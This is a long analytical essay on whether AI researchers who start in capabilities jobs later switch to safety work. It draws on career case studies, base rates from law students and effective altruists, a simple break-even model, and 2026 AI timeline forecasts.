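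Joseph spent eight months on the safety team, mostly working on models that write code. He thought such models were frightening because they might be a first step towards AI that improves itself, and he wanted to know how quickly they would progress. Then the team's leaders left, most of them to found Anthropic, and he followed because he shared their values.

Anthropic had no code when Joseph arrived, and everyone was building the systems to train models. He found he was best at making training more efficient, which produces a better model with the same computing power. He later took over the pretraining team when it had five people, and by the time of the interview he managed more than 40.

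He took a capabilities job intending to move to safety, and he did move, as the plan requires. Within about a year he was doing capabilities work again, and he has had far more influence on capabilities than he could have had at Vicarious. A researcher would have counted him as a success in 2020 but as a capabilities worker in 2024.

Joseph would probably object to that second label because he doesn't see capabilities and safety as separate tracks. He thinks Anthropic needs strong models to do useful safety research and to set an example for other companies. He joined OpenAI's safety team for similar reasons, so his career isn't a clear case of value drift. But leading pretraining is one of the clearest examples of capabilities work when that work is defined by its main effect.

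He is also sceptical of taking a capabilities job to build career capital. He thinks the field is young enough for newcomers to contribute quickly, and that two years of training is a long time for someone who expects AGI in five years.

### Other people who moved

John Schulman helped found OpenAI just after finishing his doctorate and stayed for almost nine years. He worked on methods that made its models much more useful, including the WebGPT project that led to ChatGPT. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to deepen his "focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work (Fortune, 2024). This looks like a senior capabilities researcher moving to safety, but he left Anthropic about six months later and became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that builds AI models.

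*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists Schulman among the people working on AGI safety who left OpenAI that year. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term risks of AGI and that only about 16 remained. He described those who left as giving up one by one. He had become a critic of the company, but he had also worked with many of the people he counted.

OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff, but most of them may still work in safety. Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, and Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit. Some of those who stayed at OpenAI moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern of safety-minded researchers leaving OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, but doesn't give a rate. A safety researcher who joins a new venture may end up building its models.

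Several famous researchers turned to safety late in their careers. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist for years before he and Leike began leading its team on controlling superhuman AI. He resigned in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends both to build superintelligence and to make it safe, so his current work is hard to classify too. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, shifted his research towards safety the same year and later founded a nonprofit to pursue it.

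These people show that a long career in capabilities doesn't always make someone dismiss the risks. But none of them seems to have gone into AI planning to leave for safety, so they aren't evidence that the plan to switch later works. They changed their minds after decades of work, when AI progressed faster than they had expected. The plan requires a graduate who is already worried about the risks to stay worried while working in capabilities.

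The founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, moved in the opposite direction, towards capabilities work. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures and forecasts AI progress and has received millions of dollars from funders worried about AI risk. When they left to start the company, some people in the safety community felt betrayed and argued that organisations like Epoch should be more careful about whom they hire. Others replied that a forecasting organisation would produce biased forecasts if it hired only people who were worried about AI risk.

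Whether the three moved from safety to capabilities depends partly on whether forecasting AI counts as safety work, and partly on what they believed at the time. When Barnett defended the company, he said he still thought that speeding up AI was probably good for the world. If he already thought so at Epoch, he changed jobs without changing his aims, and it would be wrong to infer value drift from his employers alone.

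### Why famous cases can't give a rate

Counting the moves in each direction among the people above doesn't show how common switching is or how often it is temporary, because nobody knows how many people started out with the same intention as Joseph.

The people on the list also aren't representative of everyone who starts in capabilities. Journalists wrote about Schulman because he had co-founded OpenAI. They wouldn't write about an engineer who spent three years on data pipelines and then moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, or about one who planned the same move but hasn't made it. Both kinds of people are missing from the list, so the known cases could make switching look either more or less common than it is. People who never switched are probably harder to find, because there was no move to report.

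Senior people also have choices that others lack. Any safety organisation would have found a post for Schulman, while Joseph needed three attempts even though he had research experience and an employer that let him study safety for half the week. Joseph also joined OpenAI's safety team when very few people worked on large language models. Someone applying in 2026 has far more competition, but also far more jobs to apply for.

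The cases still show that people move in both directions, that some move more than once, and that a crisis at a company can lead a whole group to move. Any study that measures a rate has to be able to record all of this.

### The study that would answer the question

Researchers would need to enrol people before anyone knows how their careers turn out, ideally between accepting a capabilities job and starting it. Career advisers and university groups meet many such people, and fellowships could help researchers find more. About 2,200 people applied to MATS, an AI safety fellowship, for summer 2026, and about 120 got offers. Some of the roughly 2,000 who didn't will have taken capabilities jobs.

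The study should include three groups. The first would be people who take a capabilities job and intend to switch to safety. The second would be people who take similar jobs without that intention, since some of them will reach safety anyway and the intention may add little. The third would be people who want to work on safety but start with a doctorate or an ordinary software job. If 20% of the first group reached safety work within five years, starting in capabilities would look like a good plan if only 10% of the third group did, and a bad one if 40% did. Because people choose their own jobs, the groups would also differ in other ways, so the researchers would have to compare people with similar skills and job offers.

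A study of a few hundred people could usefully estimate how many move from capabilities to safety. If the true rate were 20%, following 400 people would normally give an estimate between about 16% and 24%. Distinguishing a rate of 10% in one group from 20% in another would take about 200 people in each.

At the start, everyone would write down whether they intend to move to safety, by what date, into what kind of role, and what might change their mind. They would also say how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and explain why in their own words. Years later, researchers could use these answers to help distinguish drift from learning. They should also record each person's other job offers, how many safety jobs they had applied for, when their shares vest, and how many of their friends work on safety. These details would help show why some people never moved.

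Classifying jobs as safety or capabilities would be the hardest part, because the name of the employer or team isn't enough. Joseph recalls that shortly before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, serious problems came up and his team was short of people. Ethan Perez, who led safety research, and most of Perez's team spent two weeks helping them, so during that time these safety researchers were doing capabilities work.

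So the study should ask people each year how they spent their time. Two people should then classify the answers separately, without seeing the name of the respondent's employer or team or knowing what the respondent had intended. They would need categories for work that is both safety and capabilities, and for work that is neither. It would be sensible to report the results under both a strict and a loose definition of safety work, so that readers could see how much the results depend on the definition.

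The definitions must also stay the same throughout, even though the field's subject matter can change quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that more than half of safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models, while by 2025 about 60% were about robustness, defence against attacks, limiting what models can do and working out how they might cause harm. If the classifiers start to count robustness as safety in the third year, an engineer who has worked on it all along will appear to have switched.

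The study should probably follow people for at least five years, because share grants commonly vest over four, and it should keep following them after they move to safety. A move should count only once someone has done mostly safety work for a year, so Schulman's few months at Anthropic wouldn't count, and neither would Joseph's eight months on OpenAI's safety team. The researchers might want to record such short periods separately, since a person can do valuable work in eight months.

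The researchers could publish estimates before the five years were up. Each year, they would divide the number of people who switched that year by the number who hadn't switched by the start of it. Suppose 20 out of 400 switch in the first year, which is 5%, and 38 of the remaining 380 switch in the second, which is 10%. After two years, 95% of 90%, or 85.5%, still haven't switched, so 14.5% have. People who enrolled late would count only for the years in which the study had followed them, so they wouldn't be treated as people who never switch just because they had started recently.

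Some people will stop replying, as most MATS alumni did. The researchers could ask participants at the start for permission to look up their public profiles and for the name of a friend who would know where to find them. If they still can't trace some people, they should publish two rates, one assuming that all of those people switched and one assuming that none did. A wide gap between the two would show readers that the study had settled little.

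Five years is a long wait for people choosing a job now, especially if they expect AGI sooner. A quicker study could use old records. 80,000 Hours was in touch with Joseph when he worked at Vicarious, so its advisers may well have notes on other people who said they would take a capabilities job first and move to safety later. With those people's permission, an independent researcher could list everyone who said so in 2020 or 2021 and find out where they work now. The notes would be incomplete, and people who ask for career advice aren't typical of everyone with this plan. But the list would include people who never switched, and the researcher could have a rough first estimate of the switching rate within months.

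## How often do people in other fields carry out good intentions they have put off?

Until somebody runs such a study, people weighing the plan have to make a first estimate of their own chances from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparable group. Law students who arrive hoping to defend the poor and leave for corporate firms are probably the closest comparison, since many of them also say they will return to that goal later. Members of the effective altruism movement are another, because they often share the aims of people in AI safety and several of them have counted how many members lose interest.

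Few of the lawyers came back, while most altruists with close ties to the movement stayed involved. Applying these findings to AI engineers requires further argument, because engineers face different pay, employers and numbers of openings.

### Law students who wanted public-interest work

Many students start law school hoping to become public-interest lawyers, but far fewer do. These lawyers, such as public defenders and legal aid lawyers, represent people who often can't pay for a lawyer, and they usually earn much less than lawyers at big firms.

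Two books made this pattern well known. Robert Stover surveyed students at the University of Denver in the late 1970s and found that the share hoping to do public-interest work fell from a third to a sixth during law school. Robert Granfield studied Harvard, where up to 70% of first-year students in 1986 said they wanted to practise public-interest law. Later papers quote a figure of 2% from Granfield's book but disagree about what it measures. *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996) takes it as the share of interested students who preferred a legal aid job, while *From Idealists to Hired Guns?* (Bliss, 2018) takes it as the share of third-year students who planned to do any public-interest work. Neither Stover nor Granfield linked what students wanted before law school to the jobs they eventually took.

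In the summer of 1973, Erlanger's team asked new students at the University of Wisconsin, before their first class, to describe the job they would like five years after graduating. In 1985 the team asked the same people about their first job and their current one. They learned the first jobs of 128 people, 68 of whom had originally mentioned some kind of work for social reform. Of those 68, 14 (21%) started out in legal aid, public defence or a nonprofit. The share was 26% among the 31 of them who had mentioned almost nothing else, and 5% among the 60 people who had shown no interest in such work.

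The plan to switch later is more like the path of the other 54 interested students, who started in some other job. By 1985, about nine years after graduation, only two people in the whole sample had moved from an ordinary job into public-interest work. Both had been among the most interested students in 1973, so they make up about 4% of the 54. With numbers this small, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 13%. Only 3 of the 17 people who started in public-interest work still did it in 1985, but the others had at least done some of what they set out to do.

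The 4% figure may be too low. The researchers counted only three kinds of job, so a lawyer at a small firm who mostly represented poor tenants would have been counted as never switching. Nobody asked the 54 whether they planned to return, and some had mentioned reform work only as one possibility among several. The sample was also small, entirely white and from one law school. But the figure could also be too high for other groups, because these students had grown up during the civil rights movement and the researchers thought they belonged to one of the most idealistic generations ever to study law.

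Bliss's subjects more closely resemble people who plan to switch later. He drew on 153 interviews at an elite law school and focused on students who preferred public-interest jobs in their first year but accepted offers from large firms in their second. They often told friends that they would stay at the firm only temporarily, to pay off debt and get some training before turning to public-interest work.

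Bliss cites After the JD, a national study that follows lawyers through their careers, to show that some lawyers do go back. Among those who worked at firms with more than 250 lawyers two or three years after graduating, 7.2% were in public-interest settings by their twelfth year. Only 0.2% were in legal services or public defence, the kind of work that the Wisconsin study mostly counted. The 7.2% is a share of everyone at those firms, including people who never wanted to leave. If a third of them had once meant to do public-interest work, as at Denver, and everyone who moved came from that third, then about 22% of those who had meant to do it would have done so. That is a generous assumption, so 22% is best treated as a ceiling for this group.

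More recent evidence covers only the years in law school. The State Bar of California's *California Law Student Survey* (2019) included 416 students who had started law school intending to do public-interest work. By the time of the survey, 49% of them had changed their minds, as had 57% of those in their third year or later. Newman (2023) quotes an estimate that fewer than a quarter of students with this intention take such jobs, which is close to the 21% in Wisconsin.

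### Values, debt or too few jobs?

Stover and Granfield mainly blamed the way law school changed what students valued, how they saw themselves and whether they thought a corporate job could satisfy them. But Erlanger and Klegon (1978), in *Socialization Effects of Professional School*, had already looked for such changes in the Wisconsin class and found much smaller ones than critics of law schools had claimed. They suggested studying the job market as well.

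Students tend to blame debt, and those in California overwhelmingly called it an obstacle to public-interest work. Newman reports that those who drifted had a median debt of $140,000, more than those who didn't. But the Wisconsin study found no clear link between debt and first jobs. McGill (2006), in *Educational Debt and Law Student Failure to Enter Public Service Careers*, used data from both law schools and individual students and concluded that debt wasn't what kept graduates out of public-interest work. Prestigious, high-paying firms attracted students regardless of how much they owed. According to Bliss, McGill also particularly emphasized the shortage of public-interest jobs. Bliss adds that earlier research suggests students often use debt to justify a choice they have already made.

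The best evidence that debt does matter comes from an experiment at New York University's law school. *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* (Field, 2006) compared students whom a lottery had assigned to one of two kinds of financial aid. One covered tuition from the start, and the other consisted of loans that the school would help repay if the graduate did public-interest work for ten years. Students whose tuition was covered were 36% to 45% more likely to take a first job in public-interest law. If 20 out of 100 would otherwise have done so, that means 27 to 29. The effect is substantial, but it leaves most of the gap between intention and action unexplained.

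Timing also helps the firms, because they interview students at the start of the second year, while public-interest employers take much longer to make offers. Bliss found that many students applied to firms as a backup while still disapproving of them. They then had to tell interviewers why they wanted the job. One student said that after repeating the story so often, "I started to believe it".

A graduate choosing between AI companies and safety organisations faces much the same imbalance in speed, pay and openings. But an engineer at a frontier AI company can sometimes join its safety team without changing employer or taking a large pay cut, whereas a corporate lawyer has to change employer to become a public defender. The number of safety jobs has also been growing quickly. The Wisconsin figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for someone whose employer has a large safety team, but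 it may be about right for an engineer who would have to give up unvested shares and move to a nonprofit.

In Wisconsin, students' past actions predicted their first job better than their stated goals did. Among the interested students, 35% of the 40 who had joined a demonstration in college took public-interest jobs, compared with none of the 23 who hadn't. The rate was also higher among those who took part in a law school programme with a social purpose (39%) than among those who didn't (16%), though that difference could be due to chance. But none of the eight interested students with the best academic records took a public-interest job, possibly because large firms competed hardest for them. If the same is true in AI, the engineers whom safety organisations most want may be the least likely to join them.

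### Who stays in effective altruism?

Research on effective altruists mostly measures whether people stay committed, which is only part of what the plan to switch later requires. The best-known figures come from Savoie's *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (2018). Savoie, who had worked for several of the movement's organisations, listed 38 people from his first year in the movement. Each had considered themselves an effective altruist for at least six months and had acted on it, such as by running a local group or pledging part of their income.

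Savoie sorted the people in his sample by how much of their lives they gave to doing good. He put 16 at the equivalent of donating half their income and 22 at the equivalent of donating a tenth. After five years, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 had kept to roughly the same level. Switching causes didn't count as drift. Savoie says that about 30% of the more committed group had drifted, but 7 out of 16 is 44%. He later said that around three-quarters of those seven had dropped to the lower level, which leaves about two who gave up altogether.

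Most of the people who drifted had been very confident that they wouldn't. Savoie found no single cause, but many of them had been through a big change such as starting work, moving to a new city or having children. He had lost touch with some people from that first year and left them out, so the real share who drifted may have been higher.

Other samples show smaller losses, especially among people who worked for the movement or had friends in it.

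| Group | People | Years followed | What counted as a loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's more committed contacts | 16 | 5 | A noticeable fall in commitment | 44% |
| Savoie's less committed contacts | 22 | 5 | A noticeable fall in commitment | 64% |
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 | Leaving or becoming less involved | 29% |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 | Doing less than someone who keeps a pledge to give 10% | 14% |
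| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 | Doing less than someone who keeps a pledge to give 10% | 4% |
| People who answered the 2014 EA Survey | About 1,500 | 4 | No longer answering the survey | About 40% |

The EA Survey is an annual questionnaire for members of the movement. The estimate compares the number of people who answered in 2014 with the number in 2018 who said they had joined by 2014. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* also mentions an attempt to match respondents by email address, which found that only about 27% came back. But many people use a different address each year, so the comparison of joining dates is more believable. It still counts people as having left if they stayed in the movement but stopped answering the survey.

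In 2020, 80,000 Hours used most of these samples to estimate how many people would leave or become less involved over five years. It guessed about 10% for people with strong social ties to the movement, 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged members, and 40% for those who had pledged to donate but did little else. These guesses are based on small groups, and 80,000 Hours staff classified many of the people from their own knowledge and records. The guesses also predate the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors.

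Most of the people with very low losses already worked in the field they cared about. Of the 24 speakers at the retreat, 20 were working for effective altruist organisations six years later. They saw like-minded colleagues every day and had no career change to put off. An engineer on a pretraining team may see like-minded people once a month, if at all, and probably has more in common with Savoie's contacts. Someone who can keep close friendships in AI safety while working elsewhere would fall in between.

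### Pledges and earning to give

Giving What We Can, a nonprofit, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities until they retire. The pledge is a useful comparison because it is a public promise about the distant future and the organisation has records for thousands of people. *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimated that 59% of pledgers record a donation in their first year and about 30% do so after five years.

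People can give without recording it, so the organisation surveyed people with no recorded donations for 2023, then contacted some of those who hadn't replied. Nobody in this second group clearly reported an amount they had given. Whitfield concluded that only about 40% of people with an active pledge gave to highly effective charities that year. Most of those who answered the second time said they still intended to give in future or lacked the income to give now. They hadn't renounced the pledge, and many would probably have disagreed that their values had drifted.

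Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people stop giving even faster than Whitfield had estimated, although those who continue give more over time. It also found that people who try a temporary pledge before taking the lifelong one are much more likely to keep giving. The trial may have built the habit, or it may have filtered out people who would have stopped anyway.

In 2014 the organisation estimated that about 6% of members stopped giving each year, which would leave 74% after five years. The newer figures measure something slightly different, but they are so far below 74% that one good year is not a reliable basis for projecting a five-year rate.

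Donating is easier than changing jobs in one respect, because no employer has to accept the donor. Whether people keep a pledge is therefore a test of motivation that a shortage of openings doesn't affect. But donors have to give up money every year, whereas someone who moves to safety work makes one big decision and may enjoy the new job more.

Earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, is even more like the plan to switch later, because in both cases a person takes a lucrative job for the good they expect to do with the proceeds. In *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?*, 80,000 Hours estimated that it had caused £50,000 of donations over three years and expected £500,000 over the next three, as more people started work and salaries rose. Most of the benefit was still a forecast, and nobody seems to have checked whether those people later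 gave as much as they had planned.

In the 2018 EA Survey, people who had taken the pledge and earned over $100,000 were far more likely to be keeping it than those who earned under $30,000. A high salary evidently doesn't stop most pledgers from giving a tenth of it away. But these donors could keep their high-paying jobs while they gave, whereas an engineer who moves to a nonprofit has to leave theirs.

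### How much does intention change behaviour?

People in all these groups often fail to do what they intended, but the evidence doesn't show how much difference their intentions made. Students who want public-interest jobs also differ from their classmates in politics, friends and family background, any of which might affect where they work.

In a 2006 meta-analysis, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled the results of 47 experiments in which researchers had randomly chosen some people for a treatment that strengthened an intention, then compared their later behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. The typical person in the treated group had a stronger intention to act than about 75% of the control group, but their behaviour exceeded that of only about 64%.

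Changing people's intentions changes their behaviour, but only by about half as much. The effect was weaker when people had little control over whether they could act, and for behaviours that easily become habits. Both conditions apply to an engineer who needs an offer from a safety organisation and has settled into a comfortable routine.

The result can't be turned into a percentage of people who will switch careers. Many of the experiments studied everyday behaviour such as exercise, over periods much shorter than a career, and they measured average changes across groups. The experiments are mainly a reason to doubt that feeling strongly about switching today is enough to make someone do it later, though specific plans for when and how to act may help.

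### A range for the plan to switch later

The evidence suggests that roughly 5% to 40% of people with this plan would be doing safety work within about ten years. This range is a judgement, not a statistical margin of error.

The lowest rates are for lawyers. About 4% of the Wisconsin students who were interested in public-interest work but started elsewhere later moved into it, as did 7% of lawyers at the largest American firms, by a much looser definition. An engineer who likes the idea of safety work but has never tried any, knows nobody in the field and would have to leave for a lower-paid job probably has a similarly low chance of switching.

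The high estimate is for people who have close friends in AI safety and work at a company with a large safety team. The retention figures suggest that perhaps 80% of them would still care about the problem after five years. If half of those apply, get an offer and accept it, 40% of the original group would make the move. No study supports the figure of one half, which is a guess that allows for scarce jobs, unvested shares and the many people who keep putting off the move until next year.

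If an adviser knows nothing else about someone, 15% or 20% seems a fair starting estimate of the chance that they will switch, though the data fit 10% or 30% about as well. A lower figure makes sense for anyone who thinks the decisive period for AI is less than five years away, because a move in the eighth year would come too late.

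## How likely must the switch be for the plan to pay off?

Whether a 15% or 20% chance of ever reaching safety work is enough depends on how much good people do after switching, how much harm they do first, and what they could have done instead. On moderate assumptions, the chance of switching must be at least about 28% for the plan to beat looking for safety work straight away if there are ten useful years left, and 45% if there are four. These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured most of the inputs, but they help identify which disagreements matter. Of those, the disagreement about how much time is left changed most during 2026.

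### A simple model

Count one year of ordinary safety work as worth 1, and measure everything else against it.

- H is the number of years, starting now, in which a person's work can still affect how AI turns out.
- T is the number of years they spend in capabilities work before switching.
- c is the harm they do in each year of capabilities work. If c is 0.2, five such years cancel out one year of ordinary safety work.
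- g is the value of each year of safety work after the switch. If g is 2, the training has made them twice as useful.
- q is the chance that they could get safety work directly.
- p is the chance that they switch when the T years are up.

Someone following the plan does harm for T years. Then they either switch and do good for the remaining H − T years, or stay and do harm until the end. On average that comes to:

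value of the plan = −cH + p(g + c)(H − T)

The first part is the harm from a whole period spent in capabilities. The second part is what a switch adds, since every year after it brings in g and avoids c. Someone who tries the direct route gets a safety job with chance q and otherwise does something harmless, so that route is worth qH. The two are equal when:

break-even p = (q + c)H / ((g + c)(H − T))

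Suppose the capabilities job lasts two years and doubles the person's usefulness, and they have a 30% chance of getting safety work directly. With ten years left (H = 10) and c = 0.2, the direct route is worth 3. The plan is worth −2 if they never switch and 15.6 if they switch after the two years, so it breaks even with the direct route when p, the chance of switching, is 5/17.6, or about 28%. The table gives the break-even chance for other values of H and c.

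| Useful years left (H) | No harm (c = 0) | Some harm (c = 0.2) | As harmful as safety work is good (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 28% | 54% |
| 6 | 23% | 34% | 65% |
| 4 | 30% | 45% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 68% | No chance is high enough |

Even a harmless capabilities job needs a 19% chance of switching, because the person spends two years in it and gives up a fair chance of doing safety work. In the worst case in the table, someone certain to switch does two years of harm and then one year of doubly useful work, for a total of zero. The direct route would have been worth 0.9.

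The plan can do more good than harm and still be worth less than the direct route. If c is 0.2, it does more good than harm when the chance of switching is above 11% with ten years left, or above 18% with four. Someone with ten years left and a 15% or 20% chance of switching therefore does some good on average, worth between 0.6 and 1.5, but the direct route is worth 3. If c is 1, the chance of switching must be above 42% with ten years left for the plan to do more good than harm.

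### Which inputs people disagree about

The experts in the 80,000 Hours survey mostly disagree about c. Expert 8 would probably put it close to zero, and Expert 3 might put it well above 1.

q varies at least as much, but from person to person. The critic who thinks anyone able to get a research job at a frontier company could already do good safety research is in effect setting q near 1. If q is 0.9, with ten years and c at 0.2 as before, the break-even chance of switching is 63%. For a graduate with an offer from a frontier company and almost no prospect of a safety job, q might be 0.05, which lowers the break-even chance to 14%. The critic and someone who recommends the plan to that graduate could both be right, because they have different people in mind.

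People also disagree about how much a capabilities job teaches. If it makes someone no better at safety work than they would have been anyway, g is 1 and the break-even chance rises from 28% to 52%. If it makes them four times as useful, the chance falls to 15%.

The model underestimates the direct route because it leaves out that people in safety jobs learn too. If they also become twice as useful after two years, the switch must be 42% likely instead of 28% for the plan to pay off. The model also assumes that people taking the direct route apply for safety jobs only once, although someone who fails this year can apply again next year. However, it counts every year equally, which may underestimate the plan. If the last years before very powerful AI matter most, less is lost by spending the early ones training.

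### Someone who would take the job anyway

The break-even chance matters only to people choosing between a direct route into safety and starting in capabilities. Many people will take a capabilities job regardless of advice, because they like the work or need the money. They aren't giving up a direct route, so any rise in their chance of switching is a gain.

With ten years left and c at 0.2, each percentage point added to someone's chance of switching is worth 0.176 of a year of ordinary safety work, or about nine weeks. Raising that chance from 5% to 15% is worth about 21 months, even though 15% is well below the break-even chance. Leaving a more harmful job does more good, so at c = 1 each point is worth about twelve weeks.

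This depends on the person being set on the capabilities job. If an adviser talks someone with a good chance of safety work into capabilities by promising to help them switch later, the plan must again be compared with going straight into safety. The gain also disappears if time runs out before they switch, or if their later "safety" work does more harm than the job they left, as Ngo might suspect of some projects.

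### How many capabilities researchers is one safety researcher worth?

People on safety forums argue about ratios more often than probabilities. In the 2022 exchange, Agrippa summed up Ngo's reasoning as a willingness to tolerate five capabilities researchers for each safety researcher gained. If all six start in capabilities, one of them, or about 17%, must switch to safety. A plan that meets this threshold avoids doing more harm than good, but it may still be worse than the direct route. In the model, with ten years left and the same T and g, the threshold corresponds to c of about 0.3.

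MATS suggested a similar exchange rate in 2023. It thought that adding one of its typical fellows to safety work was worth adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers do things that hardly matter, such as image generation, and because safety has more easy problems left. On that view, at least 9% to 17% of the people who follow the plan must end up in safety for it to pay off.

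A member of its staff has since put the break-even ratio of new safety researchers to new capabilities researchers closer to 1:100, while adding that 1:10 isn't crazy. At 1:100, one safety researcher makes up for a hundred capabilities researchers, so only about 1% need to end up in safety. This position is far more relaxed than the one from 2023 and implies, with the same inputs, that a year of ordinary safety work outweighs about sixty years of capabilities work. The staff member gave no calculation to support it.

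Another forum argument is based on headcounts. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a fellowship sends 500 people into each field. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from ten to one to seven to one. If a lower ratio counts as an improvement, any programme that places more than one person in eleven in safety is helping. But a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean less danger, because the extra 500 capabilities researchers may also bring AGI closer.

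These ratios also describe typical researchers, and a few untypical ones may matter more. One forum user pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all arose partly from efforts to get people to take AI risk seriously. If those companies' founders count as products of those efforts, the founders could easily outweigh hundreds of fellows who went into safety. Others replied that the efforts must then also get credit for the whole movement to reduce the risk. The plan to switch later has the same problem on a smaller scale, since someone who gets promoted instead of switching may do much more harm per year than they did in a junior role.

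### How many years are left?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview from May 2026, that the question to ask is when your own work can have the most effect. This will often be in the years just before and just after AGI, and if progress is slow there may be useful things to do for 10 or 15 years afterwards. H can therefore extend past the arrival of AGI, though many people would take it to be the time until then.

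Todd plans around three scenarios. In the fastest, AI companies automate their own research within one to four years, and AI then improves its own software so quickly that five years of progress happen in one year or less. In the middle scenario, the same automation comes in the early 2030s, or further progress has to wait for new chip factories, and extremely powerful AI arrives by the end of that decade. In the slowest, current methods stop working or get too expensive, and progress stalls until somebody finds new methods. Todd thought everyone should plan at least five or ten years ahead.

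On that view, training is still worthwhile. Todd gives the example of a year of study that makes someone 20% more productive, which he says makes up for the lost time in four or five years. If they get nothing else done in that year, they need five more years to catch up, so H has to be at least six. Some training has a much larger effect, and Todd's examples are retraining in machine learning and moving into policy.

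Forecast timelines have become much shorter since May. In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for forecasting.

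Within days of METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the member of the team who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of such an AI researcher arriving before 2029. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, and wants most safety work to be useful within 6 to 12 months.

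Zvi is less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that a plan is bad if it fails either when powerful AI comes in 2027 or when it comes later. The plan to switch later fails in the first case, because someone who starts a capabilities job in January 2027 and stays for two years would not switch until January 2029.

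These are informed judgements built on a few trends, and they change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had already moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. An estimate that moves by more than a year in a few months could move back. But recent forecasts have mostly erred by expecting progress to be too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. That is a reason not to count on a long H just because most people expect one.

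### Planning when nobody knows H

Someone who thinks it equally likely that they have one useful year left or ten should work out the two cases separately and average the results, which gives a break-even chance of 31%. Putting the average of 5.5 years into the formula gives 36% instead. The result depends mostly on the ten-year case, because neither route achieves much in one year.

This favours people who keep investing in skills despite short timelines, but only if a year counts the same in both cases. If 2027 is the last chance to prevent a catastrophe, a year of safety work then might be worth five ordinary ones, and a year of capabilities work might do five times the harm. In that case the break-even chance rises to 43%.

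This accounts for much of the difference between recent pieces of advice. In May, Todd told Qureshi, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline. A senior government official already has a lot of influence and should use it soon, while a new graduate has very little in 2027 and may do more good by preparing for longer timelines.

By the end of November, 80,000 Hours' advice had become more urgent. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez (2026) asks people who have been building career capital to make a plan that week and apply for several safety jobs before Christmas. She borrows a calculation from Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on scenarios with little time. If switching takes three months, someone with one year left has nine useful months, so delaying by one month loses over 10% of the good they could do. Rodriguez acknowledges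 that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders.

Rodriguez thinks the coming year might be the last in which most people can make a difference. Someone who could get safety work now loses little by starting early, so the advice is sound for them even if she is wrong about the timing. It is less helpful to a graduate whom every safety organisation has turned down. Waiting for an offer would be a poor use of 2027, and their work in later years may still matter.

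### The case that junior skills will lose their value

The model assumes that what people learn in a capabilities job will still be useful when they switch. Automated research makes this doubtful, because AI is getting better at the work juniors do to learn the trade.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the best data. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its AI agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are the company's own estimates, and part of the rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which teaches new engineers a lot about how training goes wrong. OpenAI said again in September that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by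 March 2028.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll was small and the choice hypothetical, but someone two years into a first job would presumably have fared no better than the mid-career engineer.

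Academic training has the same weakness. In a talk in June 2026, the Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein warned young researchers that a single prompt to a new model might soon surpass two years of their work. Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) reports that he considers the usual path from doctorate to tenure risky if AGI is three years away, and recommends research that benefits from growing computing power.

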